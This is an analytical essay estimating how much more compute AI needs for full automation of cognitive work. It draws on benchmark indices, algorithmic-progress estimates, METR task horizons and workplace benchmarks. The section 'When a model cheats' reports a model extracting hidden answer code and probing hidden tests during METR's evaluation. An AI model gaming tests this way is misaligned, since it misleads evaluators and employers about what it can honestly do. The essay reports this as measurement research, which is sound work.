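Progress on benchmarks has sped up since reasoning models appeared. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute.

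Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best ordinary models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the line for ordinary models when o1-mini came out, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

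The faster trend has lasted longer than Ord's analysis would suggest. Eleven months after he wrote that cheap scaling was ending, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the fitted trend's value of about 165 for early September 2026. This doesn't refute him, because the index doesn't hold thinking time fixed. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are "Pro" versions, which OpenAI allows to use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of progress on the trend.

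The index is also more informative about some kinds of work than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures showed an acceleration, and separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models fitted those three best overall. All three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

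The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-mini, which raises some doubt about the cause. Several changes happened around then, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets, and the index can't separate their effects.

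The automation gap is measured in OOMs of compute, so index points have to be converted to OOMs. Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a crude conversion because Meta trained them on similar amounts of text. The largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, so training it took about 50 times the compute, or 1.7 OOMs more. It scores 13.6 points higher, which is about eight points per OOM. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to about 1.75 OOMs a year, and a gain of 6 points a year to about 0.75.

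Using only the two largest Llama models gives fewer than five points per OOM, which would put the newer trend at about three OOMs a year. These models' scores are uncertain by several points, so the conversion shows little more than that the rate is probably above one OOM a year on this kind of task.

Some of that is faster progress along Davidson's scale. If better training gets a more capable model out of the same physical compute, the model has moved further along the scale and the end point stays where it was. Longer thinking lowers the training compute needed for the tasks that benefit from it, which narrows the gap between partial and full automation if the hardest tasks are among them. On Epoch's even split, the first reasoning models moved about half an OOM along the scale and narrowed the gap by up to half an OOM. On Ord's reading, more of the change was a narrowing of the gap.

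The index therefore supports a higher crossing speed for mathematics, programming and similar work. It gives little reason to lower the end point, which depends on the tasks AI does worst, because benchmarks with checkable answers tend to leave those tasks out.

### Four estimates of algorithmic progress

Crossing speed also depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than an OOM a year.

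The lowest of the common estimates is about three times a year, meaning developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same level of ability. It comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about four times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three times based on the falling price of using open models. The 2024 study leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

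Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark scale to re-estimate the rate and got a figure higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A reasonable estimate is sixfold a year, double the older figure. Because this method is based on what models can do, it can capture some gains that a measure of text prediction would miss.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The estimates it reviews have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times. One reason for this spread is that many of them assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. According to one critic, correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times lower.

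The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of 12 levels on an index of ten benchmarks, its author found the least compute any model had needed to reach that level, and measured how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few models.

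Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the "Rosetta Stone" study, first objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. The author removed both and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the average, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections stand. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions. They are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Shah agreed, though, that three times a year is too low for this kind of progress. According to MIRI, the author expected 20 times for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

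Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Suppose one company spends 10^26 FLOP to reach a new level of ability, and a year later a rival matches it with 10^25 by training on the first company's outputs. Catch-up progress that year was tenfold. But the first company can't use the same shortcut to get further, because it has no better model to copy. Davidson's framework needs the rate at the frontier, so 16 to 60 times a year is probably too high for it.

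Even a frontier rate of algorithmic progress may not stay constant. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training to a few innovations that save more compute as models get larger. In their experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They had to extrapolate by five OOMs to reach the scale of real models. If they are right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from growing compute and would slow when compute growth slows. In Davidson's model, algorithms can keep improving quickly after growth in training runs has slowed, so the model would overstate the crossing speed in that period.

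### How far AI has come in two years

The table converts each rate into OOMs of effective compute gained over two years. The middle column assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, which is between Epoch's figures of about four and five for the largest runs. The last column assumes the slower growth in training compute for the best models after GPT-4, using the upper limit of a factor of three in two and a half years.

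| Yearly gain from algorithms | What the figure measures | Two years, largest runs | Two years, best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 6× | Ability across combined benchmarks | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10× | All training, as a personal best guess | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 16× | Catching up with earlier models, median | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 60× | Catching up with earlier models, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.9 |

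In the first row, growth of 4.5 times a year is 0.65 OOMs and growth of three times a year is 0.48. These add up to 1.13 OOMs a year, or about 2.3 over two years. The results in the table range from a third of Davidson's four-OOM gap to more than the whole gap.

The largest training run of July 2022 used about 10^24.5 FLOP. Four years of growth at the rates in the middle column would have raised effective compute to about 10^29 if algorithms improved three times a year, about 10^31 if they improved ten times, and about 10^34 if they improved 60 times. The last figure is well past Davidson's best guess of 10^32 for the start point. Any estimate of the remaining distance to full automation therefore depends on which rate is assumed. Three to ten times a year is the most defensible range, because those figures come closest to measuring progress at the frontier. They put the models of mid-2026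 one to three OOMs short of Davidson's start point.

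## What task-length measurements imply for the remaining compute

Adding up compute and algorithmic gains gives a position on Davidson's scale, but the end of the scale is still his guess of 10^36 effective FLOP. Task horizons offer a way to estimate the remaining distance without that guess. The distance can be calculated from the length of task that AI must be able to finish for full automation and the factor by which each OOM of compute multiplies the length that models can finish, but nobody knows either number well.

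### How METR measures a task horizon

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

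The measurement has three steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no such times, its researchers estimate the length.
2. A model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.

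The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% gives a horizon of h ÷ 4^(1/β). With β at 0.86, that is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

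A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people, so the horizon isn't the length of time a model works alone. The chance of success also varies from task to task. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

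### Horizons from 2023 to 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows of the table come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
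| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. On the new suite, the doubling time is 196 days if METR uses results from the old suite for the earliest models. It is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

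Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new tasks shortened it by lowering METR's estimates for the older models and raising them for the newer ones. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place.

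In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For a model that can already do most of the task suite, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR's March 2026 analysis of the fix shows that the curve can behave strangely near the top of the suite. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, because better results on easy tasks would have made the curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the horizon to about seven hours, and adjusting instead for errors in the human times cuts it to between seven and eight.

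The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already concluded from the interval for Opus 4.6 that the acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

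METR has since developed harder tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

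### Turning hours into orders of magnitude

METR plots horizons against release dates. A post on LessWrong, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plots them against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute instead. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a horizon about five times as long. Put another way, the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.694, because 10^0.694 is about 5. With an exponent a, the compute needed to reach a longer horizon is:

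OOMs needed = log₁₀(target horizon ÷ current horizon) ÷ a

The post uses physical training compute, but a reader replied with a similar exercise that used effective compute and put one-month tasks about 3.5 orders of magnitude beyond o3. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, about 83 times o3's two-hour horizon, so the reply implies an exponent of about 0.55. The reader used o3's guesses about the effective compute of OpenAI's models, and warned that the exercise didn't really make sense.

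Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that Time Horizon 1.1 can reliably measure. A working month is 10.4 times as long. The base-10 logarithm of 10.4 is 1.02, and dividing that by the two exponents gives 1.5 and 1.9 OOMs of compute. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which gives 3.0 and 3.8 OOMs.

Errors in the starting horizon don't change these answers much, and the target length and the exponent matter more. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, the distance grows by only 0.4 to 0.5 OOMs. Most of METR's statistical problems in measuring a single model are about this size.

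### How long a task full automation requires

The table gives the distance from a 16-hour horizon to several possible targets, in OOMs.

| Target | Working hours | Exponent 0.694 | Exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 40 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Month | 167 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Year | 2,000 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Decade | 20,000 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Century | 200,000 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by three to ten each year, the models of mid-2026 are five to seven orders of magnitude short of Davidson's end point. If full automation requires models to complete tasks that take a person a working year, the implied end point is therefore lower than his, while a requirement of a decade or a century roughly agrees with it.

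The target horizon for full automation may be short. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them. Much of an employee's work in a year might also divide into pieces of a few days each, linked by notes. If so, AI with a one-month horizon could do nearly all of it.

But some work doesn't divide so easily. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A research programme or a new business can be like this for years.

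Even the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons asks whether AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. The task suite can't settle this, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person, whereas most months-long human projects do.

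The unit of time can also cause mistakes. The LessWrong post estimates that a training run of 10^31 FLOP, close to the most that 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do in a year, would give a horizon of 2.5 months. A commenter pointed out that if those months are counted around the clock, they equal about one working year. Confusing a calendar year of 8,760 hours with a working year of 2,000 hours changes the distance by about one OOM.

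### Why the exponent is uncertain

Models got more compute and better algorithms over the same years, so the exponent of 0.694 reflects the effects of both, not of compute alone, as the post acknowledges. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

The 1.5 OOMs to a working month therefore measure physical compute alone, with algorithms improving at the same time. If training runs grow 4.5 times a year and algorithms improve three to ten times a year, each OOM of physical compute comes with another 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs from algorithms. The distance to a working month would then be 2.5 to 3.7 OOMs on Davidson's scale, so the low end of the worked example is too low if read as effective compute.

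The data behind the exponent are also thin. Horizons correlate moderately with compute (R² = 0.73) and more closely with release dates. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several of the models with the longest horizons, including o3. The four GPT models alone fit a line much better, and they give a lower exponent of 0.509. A commenter noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained to reason, lie above that line. So some of the steeper slope in the full data probably comes from this new kind of training, not just from more compute.

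Dividing the yearly growth in horizons by the yearly growth in effective compute also gives the exponent. The table uses METR's doubling times and two of the growth rates already used for the largest training runs. The last two columns show the remaining OOMs of compute, starting from a 16-hour horizon.

| Horizon doubles every | Yearly gain from algorithms | Exponent | To a working month | To a working year |
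|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3× | 0.47 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 207 days | 10× | 0.32 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 131 days | 3× | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 131 days | 10× | 0.51 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 89 days | 3× | 1.09 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 89 days | 10× | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

In the first row, the task horizon doubles every 207 days, which is 0.53 OOMs a year. Effective compute grows by 1.13 OOMs a year, so the horizon grows by 0.47 OOMs (0.53 ÷ 1.13) for each OOM of effective compute. The effective compute still needed to reach a horizon of one working year ranges from 1.9 to 6.5 OOMs, even though every row uses METR's own trends. The rows with an 89-day doubling time deserve less weight, because growth since 2024 includes the switch to reasoning models and longer thinking, neither of which is an increase in training compute.

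None of this affects the projected dates as long as compute and task horizons both keep growing at their current rates. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at 89 days per doubling and 23 months at 207. But if compute growth slows, estimating how much horizon growth will slow with it requires the exponent.

Models that share the same algorithms would be better evidence, because they separate the effect of compute from algorithmic progress. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per OOM of compute, but fewer than five per OOM between the two largest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on this index go with a doubling of the 80% horizon. This implies an exponent of about 0.5, or 0.3 if the largest models are the better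 guide. A horizon of one working year would then be about 4.4 to 7 OOMs away. Both conversions are rough, and the Llama models weren't trained to reason at length, but the comparison is a reason to prefer exponents of about 0.5 or less over the post's 0.694.

The exponent may also change with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily at other lengths. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

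Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, so an exponent fitted to that period is probably too high for longer tasks. The easy stretch doesn't explain the progress of 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already an hour. Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours nine months later, a doubling about every four months.

Researchers have tried to connect task length to compute before. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, from work at Epoch AI, examined the horizon-length argument Davidson used, that tasks with slower feedback need more training compute. It tentatively concluded that the argument couldn't give usable compute estimates, because horizon length is hard to measure and developers can save compute by training a model on easier tasks first. The second problem also affects METR's trend, since a better sequence of training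 tasks could lengthen horizons without more compute.

### Objections that lengthen the distance

A model that fails half the time can't replace a worker in most jobs. If full automation requires 80% success at the target length, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the distance grows by 1.0 to 1.3 OOMs of compute at the worked example's two exponents. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, closer to a tenth of its 50% horizon, but METR suspects that its curves underestimate 80% horizons.

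Some work needs success rates of 98% or more. With β at 0.86, METR's formula converts a 50% horizon of 16 hours to a 98% horizon of about ten minutes, which would add roughly three orders of magnitude to the remaining compute. But this calculation extrapolates the curve well beyond what the data can support. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, and its whole suite has fewer.

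A model's horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, like recent hires. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and models performed about as expected from the contractors' times. A model with a 16-hour horizon might therefore have an even chance of completing work that takes an experienced insider between one and three hours.

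OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These rates put the 50% horizon on real research between two and three hours.

If full automation means doing work that would take an experienced employee a year, the correction for context adds 1.0 to 2.3 OOMs. Naam estimates that the horizon for real tasks at 80% success is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest. This larger gap would add 2.2 to 2.9 OOMs, but it already includes the difference between insiders and newcomers, so adding the two corrections together would count that difference twice.

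Nearly all of METR's tasks are software work. On computer tasks that depend on vision, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which at the same exponents means another 2.3 to 3.6 OOMs of compute. Even within software, models do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those that give no clear feedback, than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they have improved on both at about the same rate. Messiness therefore seems to add a fixed number of OOMs instead of slowing progress.

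Davidson's definition also weights tasks by pay rather than length. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded at it. METR acknowledges in its note that this is unexplained, since higher pay should usually mean more hours. If length is a poor guide to difficulty in paid work, a long horizon on METR's suite might correspond to a smaller or larger share of the economy than it seems to.

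### Objections that shorten it

If the exponent is constant, no finite amount of compute produces an unlimited horizon. People don't seem to have a fixed limit on the length of project they can complete, so AI that could do everything people do might not have one either. METR's note calls this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10% fewer OOMs of compute than the one before. At an exponent of 0.55, the first doubling takes 0.55 OOMs and the second takes 0.49. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon of a working month is then 1.6 OOMs away, instead of the 1.9 it would be if every doubling took 0.55. A working year is 2.8 OOMs away instead of 3.8, and a century is 4.2 instead of 7.4. All the doublings together add up to 5.5 OOMs, so under this assumption the horizon is unlimited beyond that point.

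The 10% figure is only an illustration, and there is little data to replace it. METR found that an exponential curve fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But a trend that bends slowly would be hard to detect over a few years. According to METR's note, changing this one assumption in a prominent forecasting model moves the arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

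The starting horizon of 16 hours may also be too short, because it is the limit of the suite rather than a measurement of the best models in late 2026. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The chart uses an Anthropic index to put the best models at 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 35 hours shortens every distance by about half an OOM, a much smaller correction than those for reliability or context.

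### When a model cheats

For the newest models, even the direction of the correction can depend on how METR scores a run. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer in one task, and submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests in others.

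METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

At the worked example's exponents, a working year is 3.2 to 4.1 OOMs from the lowest horizon, 2.1 to 2.6 from the discarded-data estimate and at most 1.3 to 1.6 from the highest. The lowest horizon, which counts every cheat as a failure, is the most useful for judging automation, since an employer wouldn't want a program that only passes its tests by exploiting them. But it can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly.

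### From remaining distance to the width of the gap

To get the width of Davidson's gap, replace today's horizon with the one at which AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks:

width = log₁₀(horizon at 100% ÷ horizon at 20%) ÷ a

If AI can automate 20% of cognitive work with a horizon of one working day and 100% with a horizon of one year, the compute gap is 3.5 to 4.4 OOMs at the same two exponents, close to Davidson's estimate of four. If a one-hour horizon is enough for 20%, the gap grows to 4.8 to 6.0 OOMs. If 20% requires a horizon of one week and 100% requires one month, the gap is only about one OOM.

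METR's data can't show which of these pairs is right, because its tasks aren't a sample of the world's paid work. The formula also assumes that work of a given length is about equally hard for AI. That is a reasonable approximation within METR's suite, but Davidson's 20% could come mostly from work in which AI has a long horizon, and the last few percent from work in which its horizon is still minutes.

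## How unevenly AI performs across kinds of work

Length is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI. Davidson pictures a landscape of cognitive tasks, each with its own compute threshold. The automation gap is the difference between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and the compute needed to automate all of them. The gap can therefore change whenever training lowers some thresholds more than others.

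### Ten tasks and their thresholds

The table lists ten invented tasks, each worth a tenth of all pay. The thresholds are powers of ten. The last column shows a scenario in which developers have found a way to train models on tasks whose results a program can check, and those tasks need 100 times less compute.

| Task | Can a program check it? | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
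| Reconcile accounts | Yes | 31 | 29 |
| Fix a software bug | Yes | 32 | 30 |
| Draft a routine letter | No | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Check a structural calculation | Yes | 33 | 31 |
| Summarise interviews | No | 33 | 33 |
| Schedule deliveries | Yes | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Design a brochure | No | 34 | 34 |
| Negotiate a supply contract | No | 35 | 35 |
| Direct a research project | No | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Manage a team for a year | No | 36 | 36 |

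Before the new training, AI can do 20% of the work at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of it at 10^36, which is Davidson's gap of four OOMs. Afterwards it reaches 20% at 10^30, but managing a team still takes 10^36, so the gap is six OOMs. A model with 10^32 effective FLOP can now do 40% of the work instead of 20%. Full automation takes as much compute as before, though the model's users might well think it had come closer.

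In this example, a single task determines the point of full automation. Tests report averages over many tasks, so they are more informative about tasks in the middle of the list than about the last ones.

Mathematics is the clearest case of a falling threshold. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. No AI system has scored close to that on a broad test of paid work.

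### Tasks that arrive fully explained

Models come closest on professional work when the request contains everything they need. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn work from their own jobs into 1,320 test tasks. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year, and take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared unlabelled work by a model and by a professional. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

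This doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those occupations, because in the test the model answers once, without asking questions or revising its work after feedback. OpenAI also left out tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and found that models did worse when the request gave less context. The grading is noisy too, since human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

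In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of jobs in less depth. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and kept only those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Workers with relevant experience then gave over 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 models. The scale runs from one to nine, and seven means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

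Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that standard, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the best models improved from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Success rates varied surprisingly little across kinds of work, from 50% for legal work to 69% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data, a task must be more than 100,000 times shorter to raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, compared with about five times shorter on METR's tasks. Converting task length into compute, which is already uncertain for software, therefore makes little sense for this broader sample.

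The test's results may look so even because it leaves out much of what is difficult for AI. Each prompt contained all the relevant information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, with no files to edit or software to operate.

### Whole projects and real software

Scores are far lower when the model has to deliver a complete piece of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analyses. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. A model receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would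 accept it. When the benchmark launched, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives much higher figures for newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The evaluators had tested Fable 5 on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to it, but its rate would be 14.6% even if it had failed all the others, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

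Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out.

Cost matters too, because Davidson's definition requires AI to be profitable to use for the task. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. If every attempt reached the cap, each acceptable project would cost about $950 including the failures, more than the average freelancer charged. Many attempts presumably cost less, but checking which ones had worked would add to the cost.

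Computer use is another case where good results on short tasks haven't carried over to longer work. The tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take a person about two minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on these tasks, compared with about 73% for people. Opus 4.8 has since scored 83.5% on an updated version of the benchmark.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 workflows that take a skilled user a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts to bank records, finding the employee's details in an old report and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that Qwen-CUA-Max,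 a model with more than a trillion parameters, scored almost the same, at 21.2% and 53.3%.

Most of these failures fell well short of completion. If the workflows Opus 4.8 completed earned full credit, the ones it failed earned 43% on average. Agents were generally competent with the mouse and with code, but they forgot constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final checks. They also struggled when a task depended on unstated information, where a wrong guess early on can spoil many later steps.

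An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or $350 per completed workflow. GPT-5.5 completed fewer workflows but cost about $200 for each one it completed. At that price, AI would be cheaper than a person on the median workflow only if the person charged more than $120 an hour.

Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark by the company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It puts the relevant documents in a file system cluttered with unrelated projects. The table compares it with the other tests.

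| Test | Typical human time | Grader | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Professionals | 74% | February 2026 |
| Text tasks of Mertens and colleagues | 1.5 hours | Experienced workers | Just over 70% | Models of late 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | AI with a checklist | 30% | February 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 1.6 hours | Mostly programs | 21% | August 2026 |
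| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Trained evaluators | 16% | July 2026 |

Task length doesn't explain this order. GDPval tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents, yet models do far better on them. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that took people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but in minutes they can finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

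The low-scoring tests all require the model to find information in a cluttered workspace, operate graphical programs or produce something visual. The comparison is rough. APEX-Agents uses tasks designed to be hard for models, and the Remote Labor Index favours multimedia work because its evaluators must be able to see or hear the result.

### What the differences amount to in compute

These scores can't be converted directly into orders of magnitude of training compute, because they don't show how performance changes with it. Delays between domains are easier to convert. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for computer-use tasks were growing about as fast as those for software tasks but were roughly two years behind.

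At the growth rates used earlier for the largest training runs, effective compute grows by 2.3 to 3.3 orders of magnitude in two years, which is a rough estimate of the compute gap between software and computer use. This estimate doesn't depend on the uncertain exponent that links horizons to compute, but it is close to the 2.3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude calculated with that exponent.

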